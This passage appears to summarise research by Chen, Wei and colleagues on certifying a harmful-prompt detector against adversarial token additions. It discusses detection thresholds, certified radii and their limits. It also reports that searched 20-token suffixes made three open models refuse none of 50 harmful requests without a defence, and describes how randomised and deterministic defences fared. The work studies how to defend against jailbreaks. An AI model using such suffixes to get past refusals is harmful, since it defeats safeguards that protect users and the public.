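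The low threshold is the weakest part of these results. When Chen, Wei and colleagues raised it to 10 or 50 percent in six representative configurations, the average radius fell to zero. They chose the threshold to avoid flagging a set of harmless prompts, but caution that this isn't an independent estimate of how often it would flag harmless prompts in general. Using such a low threshold would also require a lot of computation, because detecting a share as small as one in 22,000 takes tens of thousands of detector runs per prompt.

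A large radius also doesn't guarantee a good detector. In the second setting, noise that replaces everything after the first ten tokens gives an infinite radius, because the detector ignores whatever the attacker writes there. It would also ignore an addition that made the request harmless.

Chen, Wei and colleagues certify the detector, not the language model's answers. They describe how to certify the answers in the same way, but consider this difficult in practice. Their bound is the best possible given only the share of flagged copies, so a stronger one would require more facts about the network. They suggest Lipschitz continuity as one such fact, but using it would bring back the problem of later layers.

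They also attacked three open models directly by searching for 20-token additions to the same 50 requests. Without a defence, the models refused none of the requests. Four defences without randomness, such as an added safety reminder, left refusal rates at 0 to 2 percent when the search could take the defence into account. Defences that randomly alter the prompt kept them at 62 to 88 percent. Chen, Wei and colleagues warn against reading this as real robustness, because randomness makes the search harder without removing the prompts that would succeed. They also detect refusals only by checking for certain stock phrases.

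For short requests, the certified radii are already close to the largest that would make sense. Chen, Wei and colleagues estimated by hand how many tokens they would have to remove from each request to make it harmless, and the average was about three. An accurate detector should change its verdict at that point, so its radius should be about two. The attacks add 20 tokens and leave the request just as harmful. Therefore, no radius measured in tokens separates the prompts that a model should refuse from the ones it should answer.
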